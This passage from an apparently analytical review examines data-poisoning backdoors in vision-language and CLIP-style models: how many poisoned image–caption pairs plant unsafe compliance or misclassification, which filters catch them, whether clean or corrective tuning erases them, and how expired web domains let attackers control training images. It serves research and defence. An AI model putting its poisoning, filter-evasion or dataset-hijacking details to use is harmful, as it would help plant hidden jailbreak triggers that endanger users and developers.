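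But this is only indirect evidence about LLaVA, because CLIP learns by comparing the images and captions within each batch. CLIP's loss on a poisoned pair therefore depends on the other pairs in the batch, which change when clean data dilutes the poison. In LLaVA, the loss on a poisoned caption doesn't depend on the other examples in the batch.

Other experiments on CLIP don't cleanly separate the effect of the number of poisoned pairs from that of their fraction. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) found that a model misclassified a chosen picture more often as the number of poisoned texts rose, levelling off at 35 per picture, but the training set stayed at about a million pairs, so the fraction rose too. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) had more success attacking a set of one million pairs than Carlini and Terzis had with three million.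 But it measured success over 16 pictures in one training run, while they compared 32 separately trained models, so the smaller dataset may not be the reason.

How a model is trained and tested can matter more than the number of poisoned pairs. In *CleanCLIP* (2023), 75 poisoned pairs in the 3-million-pair Conceptual Captions collection produced a patch backdoor that worked 95.26% of the time, while Carlini and Terzis needed 300 pairs in the same collection to reach 50%. Neither the count nor the fraction of poisoned pairs can explain why a quarter as many worked so much better. Success in *CleanCLIP* rose to 98.1% with 300 pairs and above 99% with 1,500, so even the lowest count was close to the maximum.

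*ToxicTextCLIP* also measured how success changed during training. Each of its 24 attacks used 35 poisoned texts to try to make the model misclassify one chosen picture. Half the attacks worked by the second pass through the million pairs, and 23 worked after ten passes. A study that made only one pass with the same poison would probably have reported a much weaker attack.

### An experiment that would separate the two

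The missing experiment is fairly simple to specify. Researchers would plant unsafe compliance in one vision-language model, using one image trigger, and vary the amounts of poison and clean data independently:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Poisoned pairs | 0, 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 |
| Clean pairs unrelated to safety | 10,000, 100,000, 1,000,000 |
| Length of training | One pass, or 1,000 steps of 128 |
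| Refusals of harmful requests without the trigger | One per poisoned pair |
| Random seeds | 5 |

That makes 180 training runs, which would process about 45 million examples, roughly 67 times the number in LLaVA-1.5's instruction-tuning mixture. The smaller clean sets should be random samples of the larger ones, so that only the amount of data changes. Every run should use the same learning-rate schedule, scaled to its length. Otherwise the size of the dataset would tend to affect how much each poisoned pair changes the model's weights.

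If the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned pairs, 100 pairs should work equally well in all three clean sets after one pass. If it depends on the fraction, 10 pairs among 10,000 should work as well as 1,000 among 1,000,000. If it depends on exposures, the runs with fixed passes and the runs with fixed steps should fall on the same curve. For example, 100 pairs among a million are seen about 13 times in total in 1,000 steps, so they should work about as well as 10 or so pairs in a single pass.

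The grid also compares repeated pairs with distinct ones. Ten pairs in the smallest set get about 128 exposures in total over 1,000 steps, while 100 pairs get 100 exposures in one pass. If the 100 distinct pairs work much better, variety matters as well as repetition. That would be plausible for a patch, which the model has to recognise on new pictures, but less so for one exact picture, which it only has to memorise.

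The number of refusals needs a separate test, because Souly and colleagues always matched it to the poison count. Researchers could keep 100,000 clean pairs, choose two poison counts near the minimum that works, and compare three conditions at each count: no refusals, one refusal per poisoned pair, and 3,000 refusals. If 3,000 refusals weaken the backdoor but 900,000 extra unrelated pairs don't, then the poison's share of the harmful requests matters, not its share of the whole dataset.

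Experiments should also separately vary the number of clean images that resemble the trigger. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025) defines a suitable measure, the ratio of semantically related clean examples to poisoned ones. With a poisoning ratio of 1% and a related-data ratio of 1, its training set contains 5,000 ordinary clean examples, 50 poisoned ones and 50 related clean ones. Raising the related-data ratio while holding the number of poisoned pairs fixed would test whether clean data competes with poisoned data because it overlaps with the trigger.

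At least part of the grid should also vary the trigger. If the reasoning about shared features is right, dilution should weaken a small patch or a familiar face more than an unusual whole picture. A count rule drawn only from tests of whole pictures could fail for the other triggers.

Every model should be given the same few hundred harmful requests twice, once with the trigger and once with an ordinary picture of similar size. The runs with no poison are the baseline for each clean set and training length.

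Five seeds are enough when a backdoor nearly always works or nearly always fails, but not when it is close to the threshold. Runs there that differ only in their seed may succeed or fail completely, as in Fu and colleagues' experiments. Researchers should therefore publish every run and add seeds wherever the runs disagree. If they published only an average, a backdoor that works every time in half the runs could look the same as one that works half the time in every run.

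## Do small doses survive filtering and further training?

A poisoned pair matters only if it gets past the developer's filters and later training doesn't undo its effect. A small dose gives a filter fewer examples to find, but the attack can fail if the filter removes even a few of them. Most defence research uses much larger doses, so there is the least evidence about attacks with only a handful of pairs.

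### A similarity filter that caught about a fifth

Developers who collect image–caption pairs from the web often discard those whose captions don't match the picture. They score each pair's similarity with CLIP and keep those above a threshold, commonly 0.3. Tao and colleagues ran this filter on poisoned pairs, and 78.07% passed.

However, these weren't the pairs behind their headline result. The attack with 83.5% success used captions made up entirely of a jailbreak prompt, whereas the filter test used a modified form. Tao and colleagues trained models on two modified forms, again with 92 poisoned images:

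| Poisoned captions | Success, role-reversal prompt | Success, fictional-character prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original form | 83.5% | 28.1% |
| First modified form | 48.6% | 22.0% |
| Second modified form, used in the filter test | 17.1% | 3.7% |

The form that mostly passed the filter was a weak attack. Its 17.1% is about twice the clean-tuned model's 8.8% but below the original LLaVA-1.5's 21.6%. Tao and colleagues don't report how many of the original poisoned pairs would pass the filter, or how many clean pairs would fail it.

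The original pairs would probably survive filtering much less often, since a jailbreak prompt has nothing to do with the picture. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran a similarity filter on their own versions of Carlini and Terzis's two attacks, which also give pictures unrelated captions. The filter removed 97.4% of the poisoned pairs in the patch backdoor and all of them in the single-image attack, along with just under 5% of the clean pairs.

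Tao and colleagues also scored modified captions with a reward model, which rates the quality of text. Clean captions scored from −2.55 to 7.73, and captions with the role-reversal prompt scored from −4.10 to 0.11. They conclude that a reward model might not detect all the poison, because the ranges overlap. But a range depends only on the highest and lowest scores. Removing every caption that scored 0.11 or less would have removed all the role-reversal captions, along with an unreported number of clean ones.

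### What 99% detection would achieve

Suppose a filter catches each poisoned pair with probability $d$, independently of the others. If an attacker plants $M$ pairs, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - d^{M}$$

If a filter catches 99% of poisoned pairs, an attacker who plants 100 has a $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63.4%, chance of getting at least one through. Tao and colleagues use this figure to argue that their attack is a severe threat even when detection is very good, because one image can be enough. But an attacker who plants only one image has just a 1% chance of getting it through.

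If the attack needs more survivors, the same filter is much more effective:

| Poisoned pairs planted | At least 1 missed | At least 10 missed | At least 30 missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | – | – |
| 10 | 9.6% | Almost 0% | – |
| 100 | 63.4% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 54% | Almost 0% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 52% |

If an attack needs about 30 examples, as Souly and colleagues' formula suggests for Llama, an attacker would have to plant about 3,000 to have an even chance that enough survive this filter. The minimum effective dose therefore determines whether 99% detection is nearly useless or nearly sufficient, and which column of the table a developer should look at.

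The independence assumption is doubtful. *ImgTrojan*'s 92 poisoned captions all contained the same prompt, so a filter that missed one would probably miss most of the others. In the extreme case, the filter catches all 100 pairs 99% of the time and misses all 100 the other 1%. Compared with independent misses, this is better for the developer if the attack needs only one surviving pair, but worse if it needs 30. Repetition can also make poison easier to find, since a search for duplicate captions would find a prompt used 92 times but miss a prompt used only once.

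The poisoned texts that a filter misses can be enough to sustain an attack. Li and colleagues' filter caught 91.3% of the poisoned texts in ToxicTextCLIP, an attack on CLIP-style models, yet the attack's success rate was 93.1% without the filter and 94.0% with it. In a separate control run, removing only the detected poison left the success rate at 79.0%, while removing all of it lowered the rate to 1.6%.

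### Filters tested on vision-language models

Li and colleagues' filter, TraceGuard, looks for poison that forms a pattern across the dataset. It checks whether pairs with similar images also have similar texts, whether unusual phrases recur, and whether deleting a phrase makes a caption fit its neighbours better. It removes examples that look suspicious on several of these measures. The developer doesn't need to train the model first or know how much poison there is.

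Across 19 attacks, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. The table shows three of the attacks on models that write answers. VDC is an older filter that uses a multimodal model to check whether the text agrees with the image:

| Attack | Similarity filter: poison / clean removed | VDC: poison / clean removed | TraceGuard: poison / clean removed |
|---|---|---|---|
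| Shadowcast | 0% / 5.2% | 14.0% / 23.4% | 100% / 7.4% |
| MP-Nav | 0% / 5.1% | 0% / 23.4% | 100% / 4.5% |
| VL-Trojan | 96.6% / 4.6% | 86.2% / 16.2% | 100% / 9.6% |
| Average of all 19 | 36.5% / 4.6% | 46.9% / 23.0% | 98.4% / 5.4% |

The similarity filter found nearly all of VL-Trojan's pairs but none of Shadowcast's, whose captions match their pictures. A filter's average detection rate is therefore a poor predictor of how well it would detect a particular attack.

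Among these, MP-Nav is the best low-dose test. Like Shadowcast, it changes how a model describes a chosen subject. TraceGuard removed 5% of the MP-Nav dataset in total, and the rates in the table imply that about 0.6% of the dataset was poisoned. That would be roughly 20 pairs if the clean set had about 3,500, as in Xu and colleagues' experiments. Filtering cut the attack's success rate from 94.3% to 0.7%. The model's score on clean inputs also fell by 14 points. Removing only the poisoned pairs lowered that score at least as much, so the clean pairs removed by mistake weren't the main reason.

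TraceGuard's success against MP-Nav depends on the encoder it uses. Li and colleagues repeated the filtering with four other pretrained encoders. With three of them, TraceGuard found none of the MP-Nav poison, and with the fourth it found all of it but also discarded 53.3% of the clean data. The results for VL-Trojan were the same with every encoder.

In another test, TraceGuard failed at lower doses of BadCLIP++, an attack on CLIP-style models. It removed 10% of each dataset but missed every poisoned example at all four poisoning rates tested between zero and 5%. In the main comparison, however, it found all the poison from the same attack at a rate of about 0.3%, so a low rate alone can't explain the failure. This makes it hard to predict when the filter will work.

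*ImgTrojan* wasn't among the 19 attacks, and a single poisoned image may be hard to detect with TraceGuard. Li and colleagues reason that poisoned examples must push the model in the same direction to have an effect, so they must have something in common. A single poisoned pair has no others to share a pattern with. It might still stand out because its caption differs from those of similar images, but nobody seems to have tested this.

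False alarms are also a bigger problem at small doses. At TraceGuard's average false-alarm rate, a set of 9,198 pairs with one poisoned image would lose about 500 clean pairs. A person could read 500 captions in a day or two and might well notice a jailbreak prompt. The same rate would flag about 36,000 of LLaVA-1.5's 665,000 examples. A developer also can't treat a flagged example as evidence of an attack, because TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of three datasets that contained no poison and 20% of a mixture of sources.

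Filtering seems to take a manageable amount of computing, although Tao and colleagues assume that developers won't filter their data for maximum safety because it would cost too much. On Li and colleagues' machine with six H100 chips, TraceGuard took three to four hours to process about 592,000 examples, nearly as many as in LLaVA-1.5's mixture.

Other defences for vision-language models have mostly been tested at much higher poisoning rates. *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (2025) describes a data-cleaning method for LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2.5, tested by default with 10% of the examples poisoned. A method that works at 10% might not find one poisoned caption in ten thousand.

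### What 10,000 clean examples did to ImgTrojan

A developer who misses the poison may still weaken it by training further on clean data. Tao and colleagues took their two models with 92 poisoned images and tuned them on 10,000 clean examples, chosen at random from LLaVA's instruction data:

| Prompt and test | Before clean tuning | After clean tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Role-reversal, picture described first | 83.5% | 20.3% |
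| Role-reversal, request sent with the picture | 20.3% | 18.9% |
| Fictional-character, picture described first | 28.1% | 39.6% |
| Fictional-character, request sent with the picture | 0.4% | 28.4% |

They conclude that the attack is hard to erase, because three of the four compliance rates held up or rose. But the strongest attack lost most of its effect. Describing the picture first raised the role-reversal model's compliance by 63.2 points before the clean tuning, but by only 1.4 points afterwards. For the fictional-character model, the increase shrank from 27.7 points to 11.2, even though compliance rose both with and without the description.

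The rates may have risen because of a general loss of caution. Tao and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning made the models better at conversation and so less likely to refuse. The models had also become more like the original LLaVA-1.5, which complied with 21.6% of plain requests. Their captions matched the wording of the reference descriptions less closely, with BLEU scores falling from 6.8 and 6.5 to about 2.4 and 2.5, close to the original model's 1.9. The clean tuning seems to have undone much of the caption training, including part of the poison's effect.

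Confirming this would require another model, tuned first on clean captions and then on the same 10,000 examples. Without that model, nobody can tell how much of the remaining 20.3% and 39.6% is due to the poison. Tao and colleagues also ran this test only on the models with 92 poisoned images, so it doesn't show how long the effect of a single image would last.

### Clean training and corrective training

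*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports that training on harmless examples weakened a Llama backdoor when all the poisoned examples came first. After 100,000 harmless examples, the attack's success rate was close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

Poisoned pairs scattered through the training data keep reinforcing the backdoor until near the end of training. A small number can therefore still create a backdoor when diluted a hundredfold, but that backdoor can disappear if a later stage uses only clean data. Developers may get more protection from training on trusted data last than from mixing it in.

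Clean training doesn't always work that quickly. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text, its language-switching backdoor weakened only slowly. The speed depended on how the poison had been distributed, although the backdoor had initially worked almost every time in every version. In one run, the model soon stopped reacting to phrases that resembled the trigger, but the real trigger still often worked. A short period of clean training could therefore make a backdoor harder to find without removing it.

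Other text-only results are more encouraging. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that after clean-up tuning, a standard backdoor's success rate fell to 0% in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and below 5% in a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model.

A visual backdoor in a robot-control model was more durable. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, 1,000 steps of tuning on clean data lowered the attack's success from 86.4% to 77.4%, and 5,000 steps lowered it to 73.4%. After the longer tuning, the robot's success on ordinary tasks also fell from 95.2% to 90.2%, so part of the attack's decline may reflect clumsier movement. The attacker in this study had more control than someone who only uploads captions.

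Corrective examples, which teach the opposite of the planted behaviour, can work much faster than unrelated clean data. Souly and colleagues planted a German backdoor in two GPT-3.5 Turbo models with 90 or 180 poisoned examples out of 10,000. They then tuned the models on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 of these corrective examples sharply reduced the backdoor's success rate, and at least 100 brought it below 30%. A similar procedure with 2,000 examples brought the success rate of Pythia's backdoor close to zero.

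For unsafe compliance, the equivalent would be a set of refusals. The matched refusals already in the Llama training data didn't prevent the backdoor, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether refusals added after the poison would remove it. They also say earlier findings are inconclusive on whether backdoors survive realistic safety training.

### How many web images could an attacker have controlled?

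Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how much of the raw data an outsider could reach. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with a stored caption for each, and developers download the images themselves. If the registration of a website's domain lapses, its next owner controls the images that later downloads receive. The researchers estimated how many images an attacker could have controlled for $1,000, and the counts below follow from their percentages:

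| Dataset | Images | Share controllable for $1,000, at least | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions | 3.3 million | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | 0.12% | 14,000 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.01% | 232,000 |

For $60, an attacker could have controlled about 41,000 images in LAION-400M, or 0.01% of the dataset, which is about the same fraction as *ImgTrojan*'s one image in 9,198. If success depends on the number of poisoned examples, that is far more than any attack in the literature on small doses needs. If it depends on the fraction, that is enough for a single-image attack like *ImgTrojan*'s, but only a hundredth of the 1% at which *BackdoorVLM*'s patch barely worked.

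However, these attackers would control only the images, while *ImgTrojan* needs an altered caption. Carlini and colleagues showed that controlling images is enough for some attacks on CLIP-style models. They replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in a local copy of LAION-400M. After 32 training passes through the data, the model misclassified chosen pictures 60% of the time.

To see whether anyone had used this route, the researchers looked for domains in Conceptual Captions and LAION-400M that had changed hands and now served different images. They found none that seemed malicious. Dataset maintainers can block such changes by publishing a cryptographic hash, or digital fingerprint, of each image, so that download tools can reject altered files. Six of the ten datasets the researchers first studied adopted the checks they recommended. But three large datasets released after the paper first appeared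 had no hashes, and an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of each for $1,000. Hashes also can't help if a pair was already poisoned when someone added it to the list.

Instruction-tuning sets are much smaller and often more carefully prepared. Even when their pictures come from the web, a model or a paid writer may produce the text, as GPT-4V did for *ImgTrojan*'s clean descriptions. An attacker would then have to upload pairs to a shared tuning dataset or work for a company that supplies the data. Souly and colleagues mention infiltrating contractors as a possible route but note that researchers have studied its feasibility much less than that of poisoning the public web.

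Selecting a small set from a large one also reduces the number of poisoned examples. If a developer randomly chose 665,000 images from LAION-400M, an attacker who controlled 0.01% of the full set would have about 67 images in the selection. In a random set of 10,000, the attacker would have one on average. The smaller set could stop an attack that needs 30 examples, but an attack that needs only one could still work. Random selection leaves the poisoned fraction roughly unchanged, so it gives little protection if an attack's success depends on that fraction.
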